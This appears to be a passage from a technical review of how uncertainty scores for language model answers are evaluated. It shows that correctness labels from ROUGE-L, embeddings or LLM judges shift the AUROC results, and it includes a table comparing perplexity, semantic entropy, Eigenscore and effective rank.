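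Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty scores with seven ways of labelling answers correct or incorrect, on four models and four datasets. Answer length alone did well when the labels came from word overlap or embeddings, but it came last when language models judged the answers. Scores based on the probability of the whole answer also do better with word-overlap and embedding labels, because each additional token lowers that probability. The researchers had four people label each of 450 answers. The model judges agreed most closely with the human labels, while ROUGE-L and Sentence-BERT labels depended heavily on the threshold, and the best threshold differed between tasks.

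*The Illusion of Progress* found similar problems with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The table gives average AUROCs over three question sets, first with labels from ROUGE-L and then with labels from GPT-4o-mini as judge. Eigenscore and effective rank measure the spread of the model's internal vectors.

| Score | Llama: ROUGE-L | Llama: judge | Mistral: ROUGE-L | Mistral: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
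| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Effective rank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |

Eigenscore beats semantic entropy on both models with ROUGE-L labels, but semantic entropy is clearly ahead with the judge. The drop of up to 45.9% in the abstract refers to perplexity falling from 0.852 to 0.584 with Mistral on one question set. That percentage is the drop divided by the lower value, and it would be 31% if divided by the original 0.852.

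The paper also compared both labels with human judgements on 200 of Mistral's answers. Each label identified 96% of the answers that people considered wrong. But only 40% of the answers that ROUGE-L marked as wrong were wrong according to people, compared with 74% for the judge. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two labels disagreed, so both would probably do better on a random sample. Showing the models five examples of the expected answer format narrowed the gap between the AUROCs measured with the two labels. For Eigenscore on Mistral, they became 0.760 with ROUGE-L and 0.694 with the judge. This bias may therefore be smaller in studies that elicit very short answers.

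Santilli and colleagues warn that using the same language model to compute the score and to judge whether answers are correct can inflate the results, because the score and the labels are likely to share mistakes. They recommend checking any judge against human labels before using it on a new task.

The same applies to encoders. The ACSE paper uses the same notation for the embeddings in the score and in the label, which suggests one encoder for both. If that encoder puts Sydney and Canberra close together, a mix of the two answers scores as agreement, and the label accepts Sydney as correct. If it separates two paraphrases of Canberra, the score indicates uncertainty, and the label may reject the paraphrase further from the reference. In both cases, the shared mistake makes the score look better than it is.

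Replacing ACSE's encoder with three others barely changed the AUROC. This result is reassuring only if the labels stayed fixed, because changing the labels along with the encoder would preserve the problem. Azizi's test of e5-large-v2 is an extreme case, where measured coverage was perfect no matter how many answers were wrong.
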